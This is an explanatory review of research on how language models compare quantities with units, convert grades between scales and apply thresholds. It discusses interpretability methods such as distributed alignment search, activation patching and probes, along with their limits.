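The direction of the errors would be more informative than accuracy. Suppose a model is asked whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, and then whether 130 cm or 1.2 m is longer. A model that picks the larger number would choose the centimetres both times, so it would always get the first comparison wrong and the second right. A model that converts the units imprecisely would get each one right a little more than half the time. Both models would be close to 50% accurate, but only the first would make systematic errors.

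### Predicting the model's preference

To look for systematic errors, Sasaki and colleagues measured each model's preference between the two answers as the average log-probability of the tokens in the left-hand answer minus that of the right-hand answer. They then fitted linear regressions on 20,000 comparisons to predict this preference from different sets of cues, and tested them on 5,000 new ones.

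The simplest set has two signed cues, which record only which number is larger and which unit is larger. Threshold cues are finer. For example, one records whether the left number is more than ten times the right one. The researchers compared both with a regression on the exact margin. The table gives R², the share of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preference that each regression explains. A perfect prediction scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Boundary cases have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

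| Setting | Signed cues, all cases | Threshold cues, all cases | Margin, all cases | Signed cues, boundary | Threshold cues, boundary | Margin, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric length | 0.817 | 0.836 | 0.690 | 0.763 | 0.749 | 0.022 |
| Imperial length | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.647 | 0.710 | 0.643 | 0.021 |
| Metric mass | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.512 | 0.723 | 0.742 | 0.016 |
| Mixed mass | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.675 | 0.635 | 0.591 | 0.010 |
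| Mixed length | 0.703 | 0.851 | 0.777 | −0.060 | 0.303 | −0.057 |

In four of the five settings, two crude signed cues about a comparison predict the model's preference better than the exact margin does, and far better near the boundary. The other models gave similar results on metric length. Across the five base models and the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B, the cues explained 35% to 54% of the variation that the margin left unexplained.

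### What an exact converter would score

The regression on the margin is at a disadvantage because it fits a straight line, with predicted preference growing in proportion to the margin. A model that converted perfectly and was equally confident in every answer would have only two levels of preference, which a straight line fits badly.

Sasaki and colleagues don't work out what such a model would score, but the calculation is short. Let its preference be +1 when the left quantity is larger and −1 when the right one is, and let the margins run evenly from −0.2 to 0.2. The average size of the margin is then 0.1 and the average of its square is 0.2² ÷ 3 = 0.0133. For the best straight line:

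R² = 0.1² ÷ 0.0133 = 0.75

A perfect converter would also score 0.75 over a much wider range of evenly spread margins, because the width of the range cancels out. The margin's score on all the metric length cases was 0.690, which isn't far below that.

The boundary score of 0.022 should not be compared with this 0.75, which applies only to a line fitted to the boundary cases. The researchers fitted each regression once, to margins of all sizes, and then scored it on the boundary cases. If the margins were spread evenly from −6 to 6, the best line for a perfect converter would have a slope of 0.25. At a margin of 0.1, it would predict a preference of 0.025, when the converter's preference is 1. Its R² on the boundary cases would be about 0.05, or 0.025 if the margins ran from −12 to 12. A perfect converter could therefore score close to 0.022, so that score is not evidence against conversion.

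The signed cues avoid this problem because they jump from one value to another, as the converter's preference does. The matching control would be the sign of the margin, which is the correct answer, but Sasaki and colleagues didn't include it in the 33 sets of cues they tested. Their fairest comparison is between cues of the same form. With thresholds, the number and unit differences explain 0.836 of the variation on metric length, and the two converted quantities explain 0.713. As plain logarithms, they explain 0.712 and 0.692 respectively. The differences explain more in both forms, but by much less than the boundary scores suggest.

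The signed cues' boundary score of 0.763 is harder to reconcile with conversion. Metric length units differ by at least a factor of ten, so in any boundary pair with two different units, the larger number comes with the smaller unit. For these pairs, the signed cues can capture only a constant lean towards the larger number or the larger unit. If such a lean explained three quarters of the variation, the model would be making the systematic errors that rough cues predict.

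However, much of that score may come from pairs that share a unit. The task allows such pairs, and for 3.1 cm and 4.2 cm, the larger number is the right answer whether or not the model converts. If the researchers sampled the units and the logarithms of the numbers uniformly, about 39% of the boundary pairs would share a unit. A model that converted perfectly and was equally confident on every pair would then score at most about 0.39 on the signed cues. But a model that converts could reach 0.763, with no bias either way, if its preferences were less than half as strong when the units differed. Weaker preferences on those pairs would be unsurprising, since only they require a conversion.

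The mixed lengths are consistent with this explanation. With eight units, only about 19% of boundary pairs would share a unit, and in this set the signed cues have no predictive power near the boundary. The cues may also fail because some of these units are almost the same size. A yard is 0.91 metres, so it hardly matters that the metre is larger. Scoring the regressions only on boundary pairs with different units would show whether the model relies more on one cue.

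### Distributed alignment search

Regressions only describe a model's answers, so Sasaki and colleagues tested its internal computation with distributed alignment search (DAS), a form of activation patching. DAS is based on causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present in *Causal Abstraction* as a common framework for this kind of research. Under this framework, a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a network if changing one of the algorithm's intermediate values has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network.

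Finding the corresponding part is difficult, because a network rarely keeps one value in one neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a tiny network that reports whether two inputs are both true. Each of its two neurons holds a mixture of both inputs, so patching one neuron gives wrong results. If one rotates the axes by 20 degrees, each new axis holds exactly one input, and patching along an axis works. DAS learns such a rotation for a real model. For the comparison task it works like this:

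1. Choose an algorithm and its intermediate values, such as the number difference and the unit difference.
2. Rotate the hidden state at one layer and token, and assign one block of the new axes to each value. The remaining axes belong to neither.
3. Run the model on a base prompt, but replace each block with the same block from a different source prompt, and rotate back.
4. Check whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same replacements.
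5. Adjust the rotation to make this happen more often, then test it on new prompts.

The share of new prompts on which the model and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Sasaki and colleagues trained on 20,000 combinations of prompts and tested on 1,000. Half of the replacements should change the answer and half should not, so guessing would score 50%. An illustrative case might use these three prompts:

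| Role | Quantities | Number difference | Unit difference | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9 m or 4 m | +0.35 | 0 | Left |
| Source of the number difference | 300 km or 2 m | +2.18 | +3 | Left |
| Source of the unit difference | 9,000 m or 2 km | +3.65 | −3 | Left |

After the replacements, the two differences add up to 2.18 − 3 = −0.82, so the model should choose the right-hand answer, 4 m. The left quantity is larger in all three prompts, so the model can't get this answer by copying the result of any one prompt. If the model instead converts to a common unit first, it should still choose the left-hand answer, because it would be comparing the converted left quantity from the second prompt (300 km) with the converted right quantity from the third (2 km).

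The interventions worked best at the last token of the second unit, where the model has just read everything it needs. On metric length in Qwen3-4B-Base, interventions on the two differences reached an accuracy of about 88% at layer 8, 89 to 92% at layer 12, 93 to 95% at layer 16 and 92 to 96% at layer 20, across three training runs. Three alternatives scored above 50% but below the two differences at every reported layer: the two converted quantities, all four components separately, and the number difference with the two units separately. The ranking was similar in the other models and unit settings tested.

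### Comparing without converting

These results support the ratio method over conversion, but not rough cues over an exact procedure. The algorithm that Sasaki and colleagues looked for adds the exact number difference to the exact unit difference and checks whether the sum is positive. This rule is always right, so it isn't a heuristic by their own definition, which requires a heuristic to be wrong for some inputs. To test for rough cues with DAS, they would have had to use an algorithm that gives wrong answers near the boundary, such as one that uses only which number and which unit is larger, and check whether the patched model makes the same mistakes.

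Some of the two differences' advantage over the four separate components also comes from the design of the comparison. Suppose the model kept both numbers and both units in four separate blocks of 256 axes, the size used in that test. The two number blocks together would have 512 axes, the size used for the number difference. Replacing all 512 would swap both numbers at once, so the model would pass the test for a number difference that it had not yet computed.

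Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran into this problem with a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Using DAS, they found a block that seemed to represent the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal", with 100% interchange accuracy. They then found that the block represented each word separately and didn't represent the relation. Sasaki and colleagues included the four-component test partly to rule out this problem, and the lower score on that test is some evidence against it. But the test combines pieces of four source prompts instead of two, so the score may be lower because the test is harder.

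The most informative contrast is therefore with the two converted quantities, which also have 512 axes each. But the result of this comparison may depend on the token position. The researchers report a search across positions only for the two differences, and then compare all the alternatives where the differences did best, at the right unit's token. A model might convert the left quantity at the left unit's token and retrieve the result only later, in which case patching at the right unit's token would miss the conversion.

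The above-chance score for the converted quantities is also ambiguous. It could mean the model sometimes converts. But a large left number usually goes with a large left quantity, so a block that holds only information about the numbers would often move the answer in the direction expected if the model converted.

All these scores are harder to interpret because the blocks are large. The hidden states of Qwen3-4B-Base have 2,560 entries, so the 1,024 axes that the researchers replaced make up 40% of the state. Each difference gets a block of 512 axes, which can hold far more than one number. The researchers got the same ranking with totals of 256, 512 and 2,048 axes, so the result is unlikely to come from one particular size, but even the smallest total gives each difference 128 axes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version of DAS that learns how many axes each value needs.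 Applying it here would show how compactly the model stores the two differences.

### Can the search find structure that the model doesn't use?

DAS adjusts its rotation until the patched model gives the desired answers, so it may succeed by making the model work in an unusual way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network with three hidden units. An input x sets them to x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output is x and comes entirely from the third unit.

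Now suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have found where the network stores x, but it never touched the third unit. It worked by activating the second unit, which is always zero in normal use. (Not everyone regards such effects as misleading. Wu and colleagues have argued that they can be evidence of real causal structure in the network.)

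In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the search may use any reversible transformation instead of just a rotation. In one experiment, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on a task that involves choosing the right name to complete a sentence, even though the language models they used had random weights and couldn't do the task. Sasaki and colleagues used rotations, which are linear, so this proof doesn't apply to their work.

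A newer criticism does apply to rotations. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared DAS with copying the whole hidden state. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on from that point. They tested 18,221 combinations of a layer and a part of the sentence, in six models with up to about a billion parameters. At 16,489 of them, a single direction found by DAS changed the answer significantly more than copying the whole state did. At 4,300, DAS had a significant effect but copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when they also copied the state from one other part of the sentence. These effects were mostly small.

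Copying part of a state can have a larger effect than copying all of it, because the remaining part can push the answer the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the patched model becomes more confident in the desired answer, so the search favours directions with exaggerated effects. When they instead searched for directions that matched the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

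Sasaki and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, so their accuracies of 88 to 96% may overstate how much the model relies on the two differences in normal use. They used the same loss for all four alternatives, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the accuracies themselves, provided that any overstatement was about equal for each, which nobody has checked. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested only single directions inside the network, so the effect may differ in size for blocks of 512 axes. One test would be to copy the whole state from one source prompt at the same token and count how often the model's answer follows. If it followed less often than with the learned blocks, the search would have found something beyond what the model normally does there.

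Like ablation, the replacements may create unnatural hidden states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem. In the example with 9 m and 4 m, the patched token carries a number ratio of 150 from one prompt and a unit ratio of 1,000 from another, while the earlier tokens still contain 9 and 4. Later layers can read both the patched ratios and the original numbers, a contradiction that never occurred in training.

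DAS also tests only algorithms that researchers think of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes it among methods that start with a candidate algorithm and then search for it in the network. Another algorithm might match the network just as well, and Sutter and colleagues cite the paper as showing that many can. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't uniquely identify how the models compute their answers.

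### From comparing to converting

Even if these models never convert when they compare, they may still convert when a user asks for a conversion. People can likewise tell that 3 km is longer than 40 cm without working out that 3 km is 300,000 cm, and can still do the conversion if necessary. The experiments also covered only immediate answers. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a related model that writes out its reasoning, did convert when the quantities were close. To compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm.

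The two tasks also require very different precision. A model needs only the sign of the margin to choose the larger quantity, and the models' accuracy dropped most clearly when the quantities differed by less than 58%. To write 41.8 km for 26 miles, a model needs an estimate within about 0.12%. If the models can convert accurately in a direct answer, they probably rely at least partly on information that they don't use for these comparisons.

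## How do models apply grading scales, with their thresholds and tables?

The German equivalent of an American grade depends on the formula or table that a university uses, whereas a metre is always 100 centimetres. A model that converts grades therefore has to select the right convention as well as apply it.

### Formulas, bands and tables

German universities often convert foreign grades with the modified Bavarian formula:

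German grade = 1 + 3 × (Nmax − N) ÷ (Nmax − Nmin)

Here N is the foreign grade, Nmax is the best possible grade and Nmin is the lowest passing grade. A US average of 3.4, on a scale where the best possible grade is 4.0 and the lowest passing grade is 2.0, becomes 1 + 3 × (4.0 − 3.4) ÷ (4.0 − 2.0) = 1.9. The best possible grade always becomes 1.0 and the lowest passing grade always becomes 4.0. *SciEx* (2024) gives these as the top grade and the passing threshold on the German scale.

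For a given maximum and pass mark, the conversion to a German grade is affine. With the US values, the German grade is 7 − 1.5N, where N is the American average, so a higher average gives a lower German number. An average of 2.8 converts to 2.8, so a model that copied its input would get that case right.

The formula's constants can change from one exam to the next. Krüger and Gref (2023), in *Performance of Large Language Models in a Computer Science Degree Program*, used the formula to grade the exam answers of several early chatbots. BingAI got a 2.9 for scoring 68% on an exam with a pass mark of 50%, but a 2.4 for scoring 68.8% on an exam with a pass mark of 35%. Most of that difference comes from the pass mark.

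The formula also doesn't specify how to handle extra decimals. Krüger and Gref report a grade of 2.2 for a score of 78.5%, where the formula gives 2.29, and 2.0 for 82.4%, where it gives 2.056. Their grades fit the formula only if you drop every digit after the first decimal. A model that rounded 2.29 to 2.3 would have applied the formula correctly but disagreed with their list.

When a grading scale uses bands, a tiny difference in score can change the grade. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) includes a university's table in which an A− covers 7.7 to 8.2 and an A covers 8.2 to 8.7. An average of 8.19 is therefore an A−, and 8.21 is an A. The table puts 8.2 in both bands, so the grade for exactly 8.2 is ambiguous.

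Other scales have only tables of rough equivalents, with no formula or numerical bands. Rock climbers in Australia use the Ewbank scale, many Europeans use the French scale and North Americans use the Yosemite scale. Drummond and Popinga (2021), in *Bayesian inference of the climbing grade scale*, match Ewbank 26 with French 7b+ and Yosemite 5.12c. They describe the match as almost one-to-one for hard routes but say not everyone accepts it. In most conversion tables, a fourth scale, UIAA, has wider steps than the others.

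Climbing grades track something measurable. From climbers' logbooks, Drummond and Popinga estimate that one step up multiplies the expected number of failed attempts by 2.1 on the Ewbank scale, 2.09 on the French and 2.13 on UIAA. These estimates show little sign of wider UIAA steps, though the French figure rests on only eight climbers. But climbers don't calculate grades from failure rates. Scarff (2020) points out in *Estimation of Climbing Route Difficulty using Whole-History Rating* that a route's grade reflects the opinions of a few people, and that climbers call routes "sandbagged" when they are harder than their grade.

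Sometimes the label alone doesn't identify the scale. The American Alpine Club's *International Grade Comparison Chart* (1999) lists two grading systems with the same symbols for aid climbing, in which climbers pull on their equipment. A climb graded A3 involves little risk in the older system but a possible 15-metre fall in the newer one.

Conversion tables cause similar problems in medicine. In *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals*, a pharmacist recalls asking three doctors to convert the same opioid patch to oral morphine and getting three different answers. Clinicians there took their conversion tables from textbooks, phone apps or memory. Anyone testing a model on such conversions has to specify which table counts as correct.

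### Converting a grade and judging a text

No published study appears to have examined how language models convert between grading systems, either by testing their answers or by looking inside them. In the two exam studies above, the researchers did the conversions themselves. The evidence in the rest of this section is therefore indirect.

Many studies look at models that grade essays and exams, but that is a different task from converting a grade from one scale to another. Converting a grade, such as a 3.4, has one right answer once someone has chosen the formula or table, whereas competent examiners may disagree about how good an essay is.

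Automated grading often involves both marking an answer and converting the mark to another scale, in separate steps. In *BenGER* (2026), a model marks answers to German legal problems on ten dimensions, such as terminology and the use of legal sources. These marks add up to a total out of 100. Only the last step, mapping that total onto the 0 to 18 scale of German law schools, is a conversion.

A model can mark each item well and still add up the marks incorrectly. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o marked a legal document item by item and gave a total of 4.60, although its marks added up to 4.80. Someone who saw only the total might mistake the addition error for poor legal judgment.

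People can also disagree about the grading rule rather than the work. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), the researchers graded ten chat-based exams themselves and agreed exactly on six. They were two grades apart on one exam, partly because they disagreed about whether to average its parts or go by the weakest part. Using one rule throughout halved their disagreement.

In the same study, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, regraded 40 exams that another model had already graded. The two models gave the same grade on 35% of the exams and were within one grade of each other on 80%. These figures are very weak evidence about conversion, because both models used the same scale, and the first had graded each exam turn by turn while Claude read the whole transcript at once.

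### Which side of a threshold?

To turn a percentage into a letter grade, a model has to work out which side of a threshold the percentage is on. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied an early version of this ability in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measured the probability of each two-digit continuation. Across 10,000 sentences, the total probability of years after the start year was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than the total for the start year and earlier years.

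In the circuit they found, attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in the last four layers raise the scores of later years. To test the circuit, they gave sentences whose start year ended in 01 to the rest of the model. The difference was still 72.7 points, about 89% of the original. When they gave those sentences to the circuit instead, the difference fell to −36.6 points, which means GPT-2 favoured impossible end years.

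In one MLP, each important neuron raises or lowers the scores of certain years. No single neuron computes "greater than", but the ten most important ones together roughly produce the right pattern. This resembles a bag of heuristics, though Hanna and colleagues couldn't rule out a lookup table, in which the MLPs have memorised which years come after each start year.

The circuit cannot be a general procedure for comparing numbers. When a prompt said that a war ended in 1732 and left GPT-2 to complete the year it started, "17__", the model still favoured years after 32 because it used the same circuit, even though the war could not have started after it ended.

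GPT-2's cutoff was nonetheless in the right place. The year just after the start year was 6 percentage points more probable than the year just before it. That gap is large for this model, because GPT-2 spread most of its probability over the following 15 to 20 years, leaving only about 5 or 6 points for each.

Newer models don't all make comparisons in the same way. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All six were at least 98% accurate. In four Qwen models, patching pointed to one or two attention heads. In Qwen2.5-3B these were two heads in layer 24, and the main directions of variation in the hidden states separated "yes" from "no" questions only after that layer. Moving either head's output along its main direction shifted the model's preference between the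 two answers.

In Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, no small group of heads stood out. In Llama, the two kinds of question were already separate by layer 13, while the most influential head was in layer 15. In Gemma, they were partly separate by layer 18, while the most influential head was in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that models can perform equally well with different internal mechanisms. A finding about how one model handles grade thresholds might therefore not hold for another.

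The evidence that the Qwen heads create the signal is weaker than the evidence that they matter, because the analysis covered only the two directions along which the hidden states varied most. The answer could already have been present in a direction along which they varied less.

The high accuracies are also weak evidence of how well the models perform close to a threshold. If the researchers drew the four-digit numbers evenly, only about 2% of pairs would differ by less than 100. A model that guessed on those pairs and got every other one right would still score about 99%.

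### A threshold given in the prompt

The start year in the GPT-2 task worked as a threshold, but the task never stated a rule. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) explicitly told models to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, then gave them eight worked examples and a new number. This is a banded conversion with two arbitrarily labeled bands, much like pass and fail.

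The researchers tested whether a model first works out if the condition is true and then chooses the word. A true condition normally means "dog", so they separated the truth of the condition from the word with a swapped rule that gives "cat" for numbers above 5. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the hidden state at the last token from various prompts into a run where the answer should be "dog". The table uses 8 and 3 as example numbers.

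| State copied from | If it carries the condition | If it carries the word | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21–22 | Gemma-3-4B, layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, 3 | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Swapped rule, 8 | Dog | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Swapped rule, 3 | Cat | Dog | Cat | Dog |

The answer followed the condition almost every time up to layer 22, then followed the word from layer 23 on. Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, therefore seems to determine whether the number is above the threshold before it selects a label.

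Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, with the rule in six languages. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 met a strict criterion the researchers had set in advance. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, narrowly missed it at the layer their method selected but passed at a slightly earlier one. When the researchers changed the threshold to 3 or 7, or replaced it with a list of qualifying numbers, similar layers in Gemma-3-4B served the same function.

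The closest this research comes to a letter-grade scale is a version whose rule assigned "dog", "cat" and "cow" to three ranges of numbers. Gemma-3-4B answered 91% of these prompts correctly, and the copied states again carried the range up to layer 22 and the word from layer 23 onward.

Two results suggest that the state at layer 22 carries the verdict, rather than just the number for later layers to compare with 5. Changing the state at the number's own token has no effect from layer 20 on, so by then the model no longer uses the state at that token. Patching a single direction that separates true from false conditions produced 67% of the full effect, compared with 3% for a random direction. However, the model could still have copied the number to the last token along with the verdict.

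The researchers mention, but did not run, a test that would settle whether the state carries the number or the result of comparing it with the threshold. The test would copy the state from a prompt where the number is 6 and the threshold is 7, so the condition is false, into a prompt where the threshold is 5. The model should answer "cat" if the copied state carries the result, and "dog" if it carries the number, because later layers should then compute that 6 is greater than 5.

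A model could also have inferred the threshold from the worked examples and ignored the rule, so its success doesn't prove that it can apply a scale from a definition alone.

The researchers had less success finding a general mechanism for choosing the label. With a small version of distributed alignment search, they found directions that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" on every test prompt, but switched it between "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, the dog–cat directions still worked when the rest of the prompt was in Tamil or Chinese, so they depended on the answer words and not on the language of the rule.

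If grades work the same way, a direction that turns a B into an A would not turn "good" into "excellent". The model could still use a more general step earlier to choose between bands on both scales. The search covered only the layers where the answer word had begun to appear, and a model has to use word-specific directions at some point to produce words. The researchers acknowledge that they did not search other sites.

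### One judgment on several scales

A model could convert grades through a common measure of quality, much as conversion software uses a base unit. It would turn "3.4 out of 4.0" into an internal estimate of how good the grade is, then express that estimate on the German scale. Research on judging is relevant to the second step.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families to judge the same material both as a rating from 1 to 5 and as a category such as yes or no. The five tasks included judging grammar, the similarity of two sentences and the sentiment of reviews.

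Models sometimes gave answers that seemed to conflict. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Converting a rating to yes or no requires a cutoff, just as converting a score to a letter grade does, and the prompts apparently never gave one. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the two answers may be compatible, though the researchers treat them as inconsistent.

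The researchers traced the connections between components that most influenced the answer, separately for ratings and for categories. They call the part common to both formats the Latent Evaluator. For the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed were shared by both formats, 9 were specific to ratings and 5 were specific to categories. The format-specific heads were typically in later layers.

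To test whether the shared part carries the judgment, the researchers saved its activity while a model processed a prompt that deserved a 5, then inserted it into a yes-or-no prompt whose correct answer was no. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed to yes at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks and 66% of the time on the fifth. The model never answered "5", so the transferred activity affected the verdict but not the answer format.

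That result is hard to explain if the model judges separately for each scale. But in the other four models, the transfer changed more than half of the answers in only 2 of 19 combinations of model and task. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the later, format-specific parts, which may not work with activity from another format. They also acknowledge that the shared part may depend on the format in those cases.

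The opposite transfer, from yes-or-no prompts into rating prompts, raised the expected rating for most pairs of prompts but rarely changed the most probable rating. The expected rating is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability, so a model that gives 3 and 4 a 50% probability each has an expected rating of 3.5. A model's internal assessment can evidently move within a band without reaching the next one.

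These results make it plausible that at least one model can write the same assessment on different scales, which is one part of the common-measure route for grade conversion. They don't show that a model can convert "3.4 out of 4.0" into the form it uses for judging an essay. Grade conversion also requires more precision, because a five-point rating has only five possible values, while passing German grades from 1.0 to 4.0 have 31. And a model wouldn't need any notion of quality to calculate 7 − 1.5N.

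### At the edge of a band

As with temperatures, familiar cases don't distinguish between the three hypotheses. Suppose a B runs from 80 up to 90 and an A starts at 90. A model could then grade both 89 and 90 correctly using only the first digit. In the table, the prompt defines a new scale, where a B runs from 77 up to 86 and an A starts at 86.

| Test | Lookup | Procedure | Bag of heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
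| Usual scale, 89 and 90 | B and A | B and A | B and A |
| New scale, 88 | B, from the usual scale | A | A or B, depending on which cues are stronger |
| New scale, 85 and 86 | B for both | B and A | Often the same letter for both |
| New scale with invented labels, 82 | No answer, or a B | The correct invented label | Usually the correct label, since 82 is far from both edges |
| Typical error | The usual scale's letter | The wrong band for exactly 86 | The wrong band for several scores around 86 |

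*The Safer Prescription of Opioids Tool (SPOT)* describes errors that an ordinary computer program made by following its procedure. The program's dose conversions matched official Scottish guidelines in 258 of 268 calculations. All ten mismatches occurred when a result fell exactly on the border between two fentanyl patch strengths, and the program chose the stronger patch instead of the weaker one. A model that read "from 86" as "above 86" would also err only at the threshold, and always in the same direction.

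Errors on both sides of a threshold are harder to interpret, because either a bag of heuristics or an imprecise procedure could cause them. As in comparisons of quantities with units, the direction of the errors helps distinguish the two. If an A starts at 86, a model relying on a cue such as "scores in the eighties get a B" would wrongly give a B to scores from 86 to 89, but it would never give an A to 85. A model using an imprecise procedure would make both mistakes about equally often.

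As with an altered temperature offset, a model that answers B for 88 on the new scale may have looked the letter up or may be running a procedure with thresholds fixed at 80 and 90 during training. Three small models succeeded with thresholds of 5, which suggests that models can take a threshold from the prompt, at least with small numbers and worked examples. This doesn't establish whether they can do so when the prompt contradicts a scale as familiar as letter grades, because the familiar answer then competes with the correct one.

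The Bavarian formula allows a similar test without an invented scale. A researcher could ask a model for the German equivalent of 68% with a pass mark of 50%, then with 35%. The right answers are 2.92 and 2.48 before rounding. A model that had stored one German grade for 68% would give the same answer both times. A model that had learned only roughly that a lower pass mark means a better grade would change its answer in the right direction, but probably not by the right amount.

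Tables of climbing grades have no thresholds, but here too a model could convert without looking up each entry. When Ewbank grades are matched to French grades, each step up one scale is one step up the other. A model that had stored only that Ewbank 23 is French 7a could count up three steps to get 7b+ for Ewbank 26. A researcher could tell the two methods apart by giving the model a table in the prompt that skips a French grade partway through. The gap wouldn't affect a model that looks up entries, but a model that counts from the first entry would answer one French grade too low for every entry after the gap.

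## What changes when the model writes out the steps?

If a model writes out its working when it converts 43.7 °C to Fahrenheit, it can spread the conversion over many forward passes instead of fitting it into one:

43.7 × 1.8 = 78.66

78.66 + 32 = 110.66

Once the model has written 78.66, later passes can read it just as they read the 43.7 in the question, so the addition can start in the first layers. The limits on what one pass can compute now apply to each step separately.

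However small the steps are, each one still ends in a number that the model produces without showing how. (A model that can use a calculator or run code only has to supply the right formula, so its answers reveal little about its own arithmetic.)

### How much written steps help

In 2024, *NUMCoT* measured how writing out the steps affects unit conversion, using models that are now well out of date. Its problems used random numbers and ranged from converting 856 grams to milligrams up to adding 81 days to "4 days 387 hours". Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy in English from 48% to 77% but left Llama-2-70B's at 44%.

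The researchers traced most errors to using the wrong conversion factors, such as overlooking that a decimetre is ten centimetres. But missing factors can't have been the models' only problem, because accuracy in English fell in all seven models when the researchers added the factors to a prompt that already had worked examples. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% to 76%.

Writing out the steps made ChatGPT less accurate on a task that needed hardly any. It converted English number words into digits with 100% accuracy when it answered directly, but with 68% accuracy when told to think step by step. The researchers suggest that on simple tasks, a chain of thought mainly adds text where the model can make mistakes.

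Newer models often handle simple metric conversions without writing out a long chain of reasoning. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) restated the quantities in 1,000 word problems in a smaller unit, such as 200 cm for 2 m, but still asked for the answer in the original unit. He tested five open-weight models with reasoning mode off, or on its lowest setting for one model, though all had room in their replies for some working. For four of the five, accuracy changed by less than 3 percentage points and stayed above 97%.

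The fifth, Mistral Small 4, fell from 98% to 70%, and 265 of its errors were off by an exact power of ten. A model would make this kind of error if it added 200 cm and 300 cm and answered "500 m". The digits are right, so the model probably did the arithmetic but skipped or misapplied the conversion. Most of the failures came from two types of problem, so they may not reflect a general weakness with units.

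Units account for few of the errors models make in long scientific solutions. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a test of condensed matter physics, attributes under 2% of models' errors to units and far more to misused concepts.

### When the intermediate results appear

A written chain could be a mere formality if the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this with small arithmetic puzzles in nine open-weight models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. A typical question was:

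A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

Given three worked examples, the model restated the equations, wrote B = 5, substituted that value to get A = 1 + 5, and answered A = 6. Like a temperature conversion, the puzzle needs an intermediate result before the final addition or subtraction, but it uses only one-digit numbers.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer and token on 10,000 puzzles and tested it on 2,000 others. They counted a value as available once a probe could read it with over 90% accuracy. No probe reached that level for A or B before the models began to write. The best probes read B correctly 29 to 67% of the time and A 18 to 26%. For five of the nine models, the best accuracy for A was exactly 17.8%, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. As the models wrote out the steps, accuracy rose to between 93 and 100% for both values,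 usually a few tokens before the model wrote the digit.

There were exceptions. When the question stated B = 2 outright, probes could read the value immediately because there was nothing to calculate. When a question included an equation that the answer didn't need, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B read the equation's result at most 44% of the time, so the model may not have computed it. Llama 3.2 3B solved only 38% of three-step puzzles, and its probes never reached the threshold, even during the chain.

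*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, concluded instead that models solve one-step problems while reading the question. In that version, a probe read B from Qwen2.5-7B with 99.7% accuracy before the chain of thought began. The published version gives 50.5% for the same measurement.

The likely reason is how the researchers split the data. Only 110 sums and differences use one-digit numbers and give a one-digit, non-negative result, so each would appear about 90 times in 10,000 puzzles if they were equally common. A probe that detected "2 + 3" in the question could simply learn that the label was 5. The published version prevents this by testing probes only on expressions absent from their training data.

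Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching, because a weak probe doesn't prove that a value is absent. In Qwen2.5-7B, they kept the written text fixed and replaced the hidden states of one equation at a time, in blocks of four layers. Replacing states in the question had little effect on the final answer, but replacing those late in the chain often changed it.

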